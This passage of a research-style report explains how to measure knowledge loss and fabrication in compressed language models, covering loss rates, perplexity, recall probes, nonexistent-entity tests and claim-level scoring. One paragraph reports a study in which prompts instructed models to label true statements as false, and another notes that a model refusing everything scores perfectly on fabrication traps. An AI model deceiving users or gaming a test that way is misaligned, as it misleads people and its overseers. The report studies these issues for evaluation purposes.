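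The paper defines the loss rate in two ways. Its formula divides lost answers by all the questions in a group, while its text describes the rate as a share of previously correct answers. For Model B, the formula would give 8% and the text's definition 16%. Only the text's definition fits the published results. Llama's loss rate under the harshest pruning was 99.4%, but the original Llama answered only 26.0% of the questions correctly, so a rate based on all the questions could not exceed 26.0%. Llama's 22.3% loss at 4 bits is therefore about 6% of all the questions.

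The grading rule has a more serious limit. Wu and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains an accepted answer, and as incorrect otherwise. "I don't know" therefore counts as incorrect, and the loss rate combines questions the compressed model now answers falsely with questions it now declines to answer. The published figures cannot show whether a compressed model behaves more like Model A or Model B.

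Other graders do make this distinction. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026), a study of KV cache compression, first checks whether the evidence for an answer survived. If it did, a refusal counts as overcautious. If it did not, a refusal is correct and a confident wrong answer counts as a hallucination.

Wu and colleagues also measured how confident the models were in their new wrong answers. They took the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens in its answer, then rescaled it to match how often answers with similar scores were correct. Under mild to moderate compression, Llama's median confidence in its new wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6. A filter that hid answers with confidence below 0.4 would have let through at least half of these wrong answers.

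That confidence is high for a model that originally got about a quarter of the questions right. But some of the "wrong answers" may be refusals, and a model can give a high probability to the words "I don't know". The result is a reason not to rely on confidence to catch lost facts, but it doesn't measure confident fabrication alone.

Calibration error can mislead in a different way, because a model that gets almost every answer wrong can still have a low error if its confidence is also low. To calculate it, an evaluator groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Suppose all of a model's answers fall in one group. If the model is 60% confident on average and gets 50% of its answers right, its calibration error is 10 points. A ruined model with 2% average confidence and 1% accuracy would have an error of one point.

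Something close to this happened when Wu and colleagues used GPTQ to round Llama's weights to 2 bits. The compressed model got 97.3% of the questions the original had answered correctly wrong, and its accuracy fell to about 1%. Its median confidence in these new wrong answers fell to about 0.03 for both obscure and well-known subjects. Across all models and settings, the compressed model had lower calibration error on PopQA than the original in 100 of 105 cases. They had also rescaled the confidence scores separately for each compressed model, which a team deploying one might not do.

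### What perplexity can and cannot show

Developers often judge compression by perplexity. For each token in a passage of ordinary text, the evaluator records the probability that the model gave to that token before seeing it. With T tokens and probabilities p₁ to p_T, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in a text. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

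Dutta and colleagues point out that changes can cancel out in perplexity, as they do in accuracy. If compression changed the three probabilities to 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the perplexity would still be 4. Averaging can also hide a large change in a single token. Suppose only one token in a 100-token passage depends on a rare fact. If that token's probability fell from 1/2 to 1/1,000 and the others stayed the same, the model would have nearly lost the fact, but perplexity would rise by only about 6%.

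Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) tested how far perplexity reflects the loss of facts in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. They rounded the activations of four small models to 4 bits, usually after a rotation that spreads unusually large values across many others. They then asked each version 2,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, without supporting documents, and counted a response as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer.

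Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared pairs of compression settings on the same model. In 33 of 34 pairs, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy. But perplexity understated the size of the loss. At the best-tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on the two sets of questions fell by 10–23% of its original value.

Two versions of Llama-3.2-3B had similar perplexity but kept very different numbers of the original model's correct answers. One had 4-bit activations and a perplexity of 8.84. In the other, Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding errors with random noise of the same overall size, and the perplexity was 8.94. Of the 777 questions the original answered correctly, the 4-bit version missed 227 and the noisy version missed 506.

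Perplexity is therefore useful for tuning one quantization method on one model. The 33 correct pairs do not show that it can rank Model A against Model B, because one has rounded weights and the other is missing layers. Perplexity also cannot show whether a model that has lost a fact gives a false answer or no answer. Exact-match scoring cannot show this either, because it marks both as failures.

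A rise in perplexity that looks small can also accompany a large loss. Wu and colleagues describe their mild settings as ones where standard metrics suggest minimal degradation, but Llama's perplexity rose by 19%, 30% and 39% at the three settings in the table above. A team that checked only whether the text still read well might miss these substantial rises.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that each model, at its best 4-bit setting, lost 139 to 164 right answers and gained 44 to 58, roughly three losses for every gain. The paper's introduction gives a range of three to 17 losses per gain, but its detailed results attach that range to harsher settings. Sathyanarayanan and Xu argue that the imbalance shows compression removes knowledge rather than just making answers noisier. This argument is not conclusive, because random noise would also produce few gains on questions where the model writes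 its own answer.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that different settings tended to lose the same questions, with 1.1 to 2.6 times the overlap expected if the losses were independent. The team can make the same check for Models A and B. Model A lost 44% of the original's right answers, so by chance it would have lost about 35 of the 80 that Model B lost. A much larger overlap would suggest that some of the original's answers were easily lost under either kind of compression.

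### Whether rare or common facts go first

The two studies of lost facts disagree about which facts compression removes. Wu and colleagues split PopQA's questions into three equal groups by the number of page views for each subject's Wikipedia article. They then divided each group's accuracy after compression by its accuracy before. The least popular group kept a larger share of its accuracy than the most popular group in 104 of 105 combinations of model and setting, although the compressed models usually still answered questions about popular subjects most accurately.

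Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that compressed models were most likely to lose rare facts. They measured how widely known a fact was by counting how many of the other three uncompressed models could answer the question. At their best 4-bit settings, the models lost 43–51% of the right answers that no other model gave. Three of the models lost 6–9% of the right answers that all the others gave, while the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 19%. The pattern remained when they compared questions on which the original models had been similarly confident.

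#### Low starting accuracy

Part of the disagreement could come from gained answers, which raise a group's score by a larger proportion when the original got few questions right. Suppose the original gets 10 of 100 questions about obscure subjects right and 60 of 100 about famous ones. The compressed model loses 4 of the 10 and 12 of the 60, and gains 3 in each group.

| Illustrative group | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after | Share of accuracy kept | Share of right answers lost |
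|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure subjects | 10 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 90% | 40% |
| Famous subjects | 60 | 12 | 3 | 51 | 85% | 20% |

The obscure group keeps more of its accuracy even though it loses right answers at twice the rate. This is why Wang and Bagci object that Wu and colleagues did not limit their comparison to facts that the original model got right.

The objection applies to the share of accuracy kept, but not to the loss rate, which covers only previously correct answers. On the loss rate too, the most popular group lost more than the least popular in 93 of 105 PopQA combinations. When Wu and colleagues removed 5% of Llama's layers, the model lost 19.1% of its correct answers about the least popular subjects and 38–40% in the other two groups. These group rates must also be shares of previously correct answers, because as shares of all questions they would average about 32%, more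 than the 26% that Llama originally got right. Gains therefore cannot explain the difference between the groups.

The result is less consistent on Head-to-Tail, another test that sorts facts by popularity. There, the most popular group had the higher loss rate in only 48 of 105 combinations, so the pattern may depend on the kinds of questions in PopQA.

#### The measure of rarity

A question about a famous subject can have an obscure answer, such as the name of a film star's mother. The reverse is also possible, as when a question asks which country a little-known village is in and the answer is "France". Sorting questions by subject puts the village question among the rare facts, although "France" is one of the most familiar answers a model could give.

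Wang and Bagci tested this distinction in eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They damaged the models in seven ways, including pruning and quantization, and counted how often each answer appeared in a large collection of training text. They looked only at questions the intact model had answered correctly. On science questions, common answers survived more often than rare ones, with a median correlation of 0.38.

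Questions about capital cities make it possible to separate the effect of how often the subject is mentioned from that of how often the answer is. Among countries mentioned equally often, correct answers were more likely to stay correct after compression when the capital was mentioned more often, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70. Among equally common capitals, the frequency of the country made little difference. This supports the idea that the popularity of PopQA's subjects is a poor measure of how rare its answers are.

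It could also explain why the correct answers about obscure subjects stayed correct after compression. A model that gets few of those questions right may succeed mainly where the answer is common and easy to guess. Sorting Wu and colleagues' PopQA results by how common the answer is would test this hypothesis.

#### What was compressed

Rarity of the answer cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers have also found larger losses for unpopular subjects on PopQA itself. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compressed only the lookup tables that some recent models use to store information about short token sequences. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, storing these tables at about 1 bit per value lowered accuracy by 6.24 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.51 points on the most popular quarter. These losses were about 15% and 2% of each group's original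 accuracy.

These tables hold much of the model's knowledge of rare subjects, so damage to them should affect those subjects most. The models that Wu and colleagues tested have no such tables. Even so, the pattern was less regular in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, where Chen and colleagues found the largest loss in the second-least popular quarter and, again, the smallest in the most popular.

The choice of compression method does not explain the disagreement either. Wang and Bagci used Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, three of the methods that Wu and colleagues used, and found that rare answers failed first under each. *ACE-Compression* (2026) also suggests that compression, especially pruning, causes greater losses of rare knowledge. Its evidence is less direct because it compares a test of broad academic subjects with a separate test of knowledge about particular characters and people.

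#### Lenient matching

Wu and colleagues accept any reply that contains the right answer, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu require an exact match. A lenient rule might favour some groups of questions over others, for example by accepting a long reply that happens to mention a common answer.

Wu and colleagues used the same grading rule on Head-to-Tail, where the most popular group had the higher loss rate in fewer than half of the combinations. The rule therefore does not always produce the pattern seen on PopQA, but it could still contribute to it. Regrading the same PopQA replies by exact match would show how much.

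The evidence mostly supports the view that compression removes rare answers first. Wang and Bagci tested this most directly by separating how common the answer is from how common the subject is, though only for capital cities. The opposite result is strongest for one measure of popularity on one set of questions. The team should therefore sort its lost answers by how common the answer is as well as how well known the subject is.

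The team should also look at the wrong answers that replace correct ones. Wang and Bagci found that when a damaged model named the wrong capital, that city was more commonly mentioned than the correct one in 62–100% of cases. A reviewer who checks only whether an answer sounds plausible could easily miss such errors.

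## Testing stored facts and invention separately

A transition table shows which right answers a compressed model lost, but not why. Suppose the original correctly gives 1911 as the year of Marie Curie's chemistry prize and a compressed model gives 1903. Compression may have removed the fact from the weights, or the fact may still be stored but this question no longer retrieves it. The original may also have guessed, with neither model ever having stored the fact. A lost fact calls for gentler compression or a document to look it up in, while a better prompt or time to reason might recover a stored one.

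Ordinary questions are also a poor test of fabrication, because they test it only when a model can't produce the answer, and those questions differ from model to model. Questions about things that don't exist can test every model for fabrication on the same questions, because there is no answer to recall. They don't measure recall, though, so the team needs two tests.

### Asking for one fact in several ways

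A recall test asks for the same fact in several forms, some of which give the model more help than others.

| Form | Example | What a right answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "What year did Marie Curie receive the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" | The model produces the fact |
| Reworded question | "Curie's chemistry Nobel came in which year?" | The model does not depend on one wording |
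| Reversed question | "Who received the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" | The model can reach the fact from either end |
| Question with reasoning | The direct question, with room to work before answering | The fact is stored but hard to reach, or the model inferred it |
| Multiple choice | "1903, 1908, 1911 or 1921?" | The model recognizes the fact, or guessed |
| Original context | An encyclopedia passage about Curie that stops just before the year | The fact is stored |

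In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from 2,150 Wikipedia facts, with ten questions for each. Two questions supply the text that came before the fact, four ask for the fact directly or in reverse, and four are multiple-choice versions. Each model answers every question eight times and passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right.

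A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of the two questions that supply the original context, without reasoning first. It counts as known only if the model passes all four direct and reversed questions. One success is enough for storage because a model could hardly reproduce a hard-to-guess fact it has not stored. Knowledge requires all four because it should not depend on the question's wording. Together, the two results sort facts into three main groups: stored and known, stored but not known, and absent. Calderon and colleagues also separate the facts that a model produces only after reasoning.

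Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not produce about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. With reasoning, they still failed to produce 11–12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but that the model could not produce without it, and only 5–20% of those that were not stored. Each question concerns a single fact, which leaves little to work out, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model reach facts it already has.

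Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly produced only 63.3% of the rare ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. If the same holds for a compressed model, some of the rare facts it seems to lose may still be in its weights.

The study did not test that, because it did not compare any compressed model with its original. The nearest evidence comes from Google's Gemma 3 family, where the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. But Google trained each of those models at its own size, and a small model trained from scratch may store different facts from a pruned large model.

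### Adapting the test to a compressed model

The scoring rule should treat refusals differently. Calderon and colleagues leave them out of the question grade, which raises the scores of models that often decline to answer. This hardly affected their results, because refusals and other ungradable replies made up less than 5% of the total. It would matter for Model A, which left 420 of 1,000 questions unanswered.

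The team can count refusals separately and then ask the refused questions again. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a different system prompt for this second pass to force an answer. A correct answer suggests that the model had stored the fact but refused anyway. A wrong answer should not count as fabrication, because the second prompt did not allow the model to refuse.

The team must also decide how many successes are enough. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, test which claims a model knows before training on them. They ask five questions about each claim and sample two answers to each question. A claim counts as known if at least two questions draw a supporting answer and no more than two draw a contradicting one. A fact that the model gets right on only two of the five questions could therefore count as known, though it would fail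 a rule that requires success on every question.

Multiple choice needs an allowance for guessing. With four options, a model that has lost a fact will still pick the right answer about a quarter of the time. If it truly recognizes a share r of the facts, the share s that it gets right will be:

s = r + (1 − r) / 4, so r = (4s − 1) / 3

Suppose Model A can't produce 100 of its lost facts in reply to any open question but picks the right option for 40 of them. Then s is 0.4 and r is 0.2, so the model probably recognized about 20 of those 40 right options and guessed the other 20.

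The table applies the whole procedure to the original's right answers that Models A and B lost. The figures are illustrative.

| Illustrative model | Right answers lost | Recovered by rewording or a forced answer | Recovered only with reasoning | Recognized only in multiple choice | No sign of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 220 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Model B | 80 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60 |

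Model A still stores 140 of the 220 facts it seemed to have lost, while Model B stores only 20 of its 80. If the application allows extra computing time for reasoning, the accuracy gap between them could therefore shrink considerably, though Model A has still lost more facts outright. Model C should produce nearly all of the original model's 500 facts if the prompt is short enough for the question to stay in the cache.

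Some recoveries happen only because the model gets more attempts. To measure how many, the team can run the same steps on questions that the original model failed. The test should also include facts that few other models know, because Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that compressed models lose these most often. The model's confidence can't replace this test, because a compressed model can be confident in its new wrong answers.

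### What compressed models still store

*Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) tested whether compression deletes facts or only makes them harder to reach. It used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to 3 bits per weight and trained a small added prompt, which has too few parameters to hold many facts. The prompt raised accuracy on one set of factual questions from 17.96% to 20.47%, but on TriviaQA only from 33.02% to 33.20%. If many facts had only become harder to reach, this prompt recovered few of them.

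Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found more recovery after pruning. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and kept only the questions that the intact model had answered correctly both in its own words and in multiple choice. For 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model could no longer write the answer but still picked it from a list. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions for the next token.

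Sampling ten answers recovered 31.4% of the questions that the pruned model got wrong on its first attempt. The same procedure recovered 19.5% of the original model's failures, so extra attempts alone explain much, but not all, of the recovery. Wen and colleagues describe the answers as demoted rather than erased. However, every prompt included a passage containing the answer, so the result concerns reading at least as much as stored facts. In the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning damaged multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as written answers.

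In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recall facts without a passage to consult. They quantized the weights of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B with three common methods. On single facts, the 8-bit versions stayed close to the originals, while accuracy fell in all the 4-bit versions. The smaller Qwen model lost more accuracy than the larger one.

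They also asked questions that combine two facts, such as where the director of *Jaws* was born. The model must first recall that Steven Spielberg directed the film, then that he was born in Cincinnati. Quantization reduced accuracy on the first fact by as much as 30%, but on the second by only about 4% on average. A model that gets the combined question wrong may therefore still recall where Spielberg was born, which the team can check by asking about each fact separately.

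Some lower-precision versions matched or outperformed higher-precision ones, and quantization occasionally improved recall over the original model. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding may have a useful smoothing effect. The study did not cover pruning, KV cache compression or anything below 4 bits.

### Truthfulness, prompts and internal signals

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models to label statements such as "The city of Jilin is in China" as true or false. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 97.2% of the simple statements correctly at 16 bits, and 95.1% or 96.8% at 4 bits, depending on the quantization method. One 2-bit version got only 68.5% right. On statements containing "not", it scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing.

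These scores measure recognition, because the statement already contains the fact. The model also cannot decline to answer. A model can therefore get near-perfect results at 4 bits and still show large losses when it has to write the answer itself.

Fu and colleagues then tested 18 prompts that told the model to be honest, neutral or deceptive. Results were fairly stable with the honest and neutral prompts, but the deceptive ones often made a model label true statements as false. They write in their abstract that quantized models are "more susceptible" to misleading prompts. But the deceptive prompts caused this mislabeling at 16 bits as well as at 4 and 2, so the experiment is not good evidence that quantization was the cause.

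The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations just before it answered, and tested each classifier on a topic left out of its training. In the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was close to 100% for both the original and a 4-bit version, even when the prompt told the model to lie. The activations therefore still distinguished true from false when the output did not. But these were mostly simple statements that the model labelled correctly when asked normally, so the result does not show that a rare fact remains in the weights after the model stops producing it.

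Fu and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. A model can score 100% for truth by always replying "I have no comment", so a second score measures how informative the answers are. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1% for truth and 27.5% for informativeness, while one 2-bit version scored 59.7% and 44.2%. The study multiplies the two scores, which gives 16.5% for the original and 26.4% for the 2-bit version. The 2-bit version was no more truthful, but its combined score is much higher because more of its answers were informative.

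### Questions about things that do not exist

A fabrication test is easiest to grade when the right response is known in advance. If someone asks for a description of an animal that does not exist, the right response is "I don't know of that animal," and any description is a fabrication.

HalluLens, the benchmark from Bang and colleagues, keeps this test separate from its recall test, which has 5,000 short questions written from Wikipedia pages and spread over ten levels of difficulty. The recall test measures how often a model declines to answer, how often it is right, and how often it is wrong when it answers. A third task, on long answers, is scored separately.

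The test of nonexistent things uses two kinds of names. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 new names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", by recombining words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They checked the new names against the databases that had supplied the real ones. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, and removed any that a web search found. The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of questions the model answers as if the thing existed.

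GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the recombined names but only 18.7% of the invented businesses, events and products. A name built from real parts looks plausible, and a model may recognize half of it. The species database used to check the names has about 145,000 records, far fewer than the number of known species, so a recombined name could occasionally belong to a real species.

The table sets false acceptance beside the share of answerable questions that each model declined. The last column adds the two rates.

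| Model | Declined answerable questions | Accepted nonexistent things | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 13% | 96 |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 86% | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 7% | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 42% | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16% | 30% | 46 |

A model that declined questions at random would have a sum of 100, however often it declined. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have sums close to 100. Llama looks far safer than Mistral when tested only on nonexistent things, mostly because it declines almost everything.

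A low sum does not guarantee accuracy either. Qwen2.5 14B has the same sum as GPT-4o but got only 18% of the answerable questions right, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. It often detected when something did not exist, but it was wrong on 78% of the answerable questions it attempted.

Bang and colleagues did not compare compressed models with their originals. They generate new questions for each evaluation so that developers cannot train on them. A team comparing Models A and B with the original should generate the questions once and give every model the same set.

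### Invented package names

Software packages offer another test with a checkable answer, since anyone can look up whether a package exists. Invented package names are also a security risk, because an attacker can register a name that models often invent and publish malicious code under it, which users then install by following a model's instructions.

*Secure or Suspect?* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen coding models at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits by asking them for commands to install packages in the programming language Go. A package counted as invented if its web address could not be reached. The table gives results for 5,435 tasks from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

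| Model and precision | Packages named | Share invented | Invented packages | Real packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, full | 8,748 | 40.6% | about 3,550 | about 5,200 |
| 0.5B, 8-bit | 8,652 | 43.0% | about 3,720 | about 4,930 |
| 0.5B, 4-bit | 8,431 | 96.1% | about 8,100 | about 330 |
| 1.5B, full | 21,439 | 46.2% | about 9,900 | about 11,540 |
| 1.5B, 8-bit | 19,566 | 44.2% | about 8,640 | about 10,930 |
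| 1.5B, 4-bit | 7,550 | 62.9% | about 4,750 | about 2,800 |
| 7B, full | 4,185 | 34.0% | about 1,420 | about 2,760 |
| 7B, 8-bit | 4,037 | 34.1% | about 1,380 | about 2,660 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 1,655 | 10.2% | about 170 | about 1,490 |

The effect of quantization varied in Haque and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it consistently increases invention. At 8 bits, invention rates barely changed. At 4 bits, the smallest model almost stopped naming real packages, and the 1.5B model's invention rate rose even though it invented half as many packages, because the number of real packages it named fell further.

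On the Stack Overflow tasks, the 7B model invented far fewer packages at 4 bits, but it also named about 1,270 fewer real ones. On the other two sets of tasks, its hallucination rate rose from 69.6% at 8 bits to 80.2% at 4 bits, and from 50.8% to 60.1%. A team that used only the Stack Overflow tasks would have concluded that the model improved greatly at 4 bits.

For the 1.5B model at 4 bits, about 2,330 of the 4,750 "invented packages" were file paths or other text that did not look like a web address, so they were not really package names. The team should count this output separately. It is useless, but an attacker could not register most of it, and it may reflect trouble with the format of the command rather than a mistake about which packages exist.

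Haque and colleagues acknowledge that Go can sometimes download a package whose address is unreachable, and propose running the install command instead. The team could do this in an isolated environment and save a dated list of existing packages, since someone may later register an invented name. It should also check that a real package suits the task and is safe. Among the real packages the 7B model named, the share with known vulnerabilities rose from 12.9% at full precision to 19.6% at 4 bits.

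### Matching each trap with an answerable question

A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on questions about nonexistent things. Every fabrication test therefore also needs answerable questions of the same form, such as "Can you describe the animal…?" with a real name in place of the invented one. If the questions about real things covered a different subject or were worded differently, a model could score well by reacting to those differences instead of recognizing which names are real.

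There is also a theoretical reason to measure both kinds of error. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a system with limited memory that must judge whether a statement belongs to a set of stored facts. The facts follow no pattern, like phone numbers, and false statements vastly outnumber them. Let m be the share of true facts that the system rejects, and f the share of false statements that it accepts. The minimum memory per fact, in bits, is then:

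(1 − m) log₂((1 − m) / f) + m log₂(m / (1 − f))

A system that accepts every true fact and 1% of false statements needs log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of memory per fact. With less memory, it must reject some true facts or accept more false statements. With 5 bits per fact, for example, it can still accept every true fact if it also accepts about 3% of false statements. To keep false acceptances at 1%, it must reject about 15% of true facts.

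Guo and Li assume that the system uses its memory as well as possible. A real model does not, and rounding its weights does not reorganize what it stores, so compression could increase both errors, while better training could reduce both. But if a compressed model accepts fewer invented items than its original, the team should first check whether it also declines more real ones.

*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) reports this pattern in a test of stereotypes. Each question came with a short text that either contained the answer or left it open, and the model could choose "Unknown". Of 50 quantized versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than their originals, but 20 of those also chose "Unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In the most extreme case, biased answers fell by 15.1 points and unnecessary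 "Unknown" answers rose by 16.0, while accuracy hardly changed. The test does not measure recall, because it supplied a text with each question, but the same shift could occur without one.

The result also depended on the prompt. Across five wordings of the task, only 12 of the 50 versions changed in a consistent direction on both measures. The team should therefore repeat its test with several prompts before attributing a change in refusals to compression.

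In the illustrative example, the team writes 200 questions about invented items and 200 matching questions about real items that the original model can describe correctly.

| Illustrative model | Invented items accepted | Real items declined | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 4% | 24 |
| Model A | 12% | 40% | 52 |
| Model B | 35% | 6% | 41 |
| A model that refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100 |

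The matched questions show that Model A is worse than the original at telling real things from invented ones, because it declined 80 of the 200 real items. It looks better than the original when only the invented items are scored. Model B declined only slightly more real items than the original but accepted many more invented ones, so its problem is fabrication.

The recall test helps to interpret Model A's 80 refusals. If, for example, the test finds no sign of the fact in 30 cases, those refusals are appropriate, and the other 50 concern things that Model A could have described. A prompt that encourages the model to answer might recover some of the 50, but it could also make the model accept more invented items, so the team would have to rerun both halves of the test with the new prompt.

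## Scoring long answers claim by claim and controlling for length

The tests so far ask for one fact at a time. A model's biography of Marie Curie may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so an evaluator can't mark the whole answer correct or incorrect. The usual solution is to split the answer into claims and grade each one. The scores then depend heavily on how much the model writes, which compression can change.

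### From an answer to graded claims

Suppose a biography begins, "The brilliant Marie Curie was born in 1867 in Warsaw, the capital of Poland. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 and then moved to Paris." The evaluator splits this into short statements that make sense on their own, replacing "she" with Curie's name. The evaluator removes opinions, because no evidence could settle them, and statements that don't help answer the request. The evaluator then looks for evidence on each remaining claim and labels the claim.

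| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Curie was brilliant | Dropped as an opinion |
| Curie was born in 1867 | Supported |
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Dropped as irrelevant, though true |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Supported |
| Curie moved to Paris after 1911 | Contradicted (she moved in 1891) |

Three of the four remaining claims have support, so claim precision is 75%. Keeping the claim about Poland would raise it to 80%. Shortening the last claim to "Curie moved to Paris" would leave out the error and raise precision to 100%. The team therefore needs to split and filter every model's answers in the same way.

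Some claims have no evidence for or against them. Claim precision usually counts these as failures, although some may be true but obscure. The evidence comes from outside sources, so the test measures factuality, not faithfulness.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023. It splits a biography into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues note that FActScore's method of extracting facts is specific to biographies.

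SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, extends the approach to other subjects. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites vague references, removes irrelevant claims and checks the rest with web searches. VeriScore, also from 2024, drops the relevance check because its developers found that it removed many verifiable claims. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and it uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them, so it needs no separate rewriting step. But without a relevance check, it would give the biography credit for the claim about Poland.

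Most later methods keep the same basic steps. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one such method, FaStFact, which extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips some searches when the grader is already confident.

### Claim precision, coverage and F1@K

In the illustrative example, the original and Model A each write a biography of Curie, and the team has a reference list of 25 facts that a good biography should contain.

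| Illustrative model | Claims | Supported claims | Reference facts covered | Claim precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 30 | 18 of 25 | 75% | 72% |
| Model A | 12 | 10 | 8 of 25 | 83% | 32% |

Model A has higher claim precision, but its biography leaves out two-thirds of the reference facts. The original model covers more than twice as many reference facts as Model A, but it also makes ten unsupported claims, compared with Model A's two. Each model has more supported claims than covered facts because some true claims repeat others or state facts that are not on the reference list.

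Making a reference list takes work, so many evaluators use F1@K, which needs only a target number of supported claims, K. If an answer has T claims, of which S are supported, the formulas are:

P = S / T

R = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Papers usually call R "recall", but it measures only whether the answer has enough supported claims, whatever they are about. Ten true claims about Curie's childhood would score the same as ten that span her whole life.

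| Illustrative model | F1@K with K = 10 | F1@K with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Model A | 0.91 | 0.63 |

The original has more than 20 supported claims, so R is 1 and its score is the same in both columns. Model A has 10 supported claims, so R is 1 when K is 10 but 0.5 when K is 20. For any K of at least 10, Model A's score is 20 / (12 + K), which is higher than the original's when K is 11 and lower when K is 12.

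Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims per answer across the models they are comparing. A model's score can then change when they add another model. Adding several compressed models that give short answers would lower the median, and those models would then need fewer claims to reach K. To avoid this, evaluators can fix K before the test, based on how much detail users need.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects this kind of recall because a median is a poor guide to how many facts a complete answer would contain. It reports claim precision and the number of supported claims instead. It also points out that S / K can exceed 1, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) and others prevent by capping the ratio, as in the formula above.

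### Building a reference list

In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build reference lists automatically. They retrieve documents relevant to the request, such as Wikipedia pages for a biography, and have a language model extract short facts from each passage. They then group facts with nearly the same meaning and keep one from each group.

A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the request, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the subject. Subtracting 1 from a rating and dividing by 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The importance of a fact is then:

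importance = α × relevance + β × salience

The weights α and β set how much each rating matters, and Jafari and colleagues favour the combined score with both set to 1. The reference list can contain a fixed number of the most important facts or all those above a threshold. Weighted coverage is the total importance of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total importance of all facts in the list.

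Suppose five of the 25 facts about Curie get the top rating on both scales, so each has an importance of 2, and the other 20 get a 3 on both, for an importance of 1. The list then totals 30. If both models cover all five top facts, the original scores 23 out of 30, or 77%, and Model A scores 13 out of 30, or 43%. Weighting narrows the gap from 40 points to 33 because the facts Model A left out all have the lower importance. On a list of just the top five, both models would score 100%.

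The evaluator then has to match the claims to the list. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) uses a question about European film directors to show why comparing words is not enough. An answer that calls Federico Fellini "Il Maestro" covers him without using his name, while one that mentions Jean-Luc Godard only as an influence on someone else doesn't present Godard as an answer. Several claims can also establish a fact together, and 40 claims can be combined in more than a trillion ways. *LongRecall* therefore shortlists claims worded similarly to the fact and uses a language model to check whether any of them, alone or together, imply it. If none do, it repeats the check with claims of similar meaning.

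Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies and two sets of more general prompts, LongFact and LongForm. They conclude that models do much better on precision than on coverage. This holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher coverage than precision.

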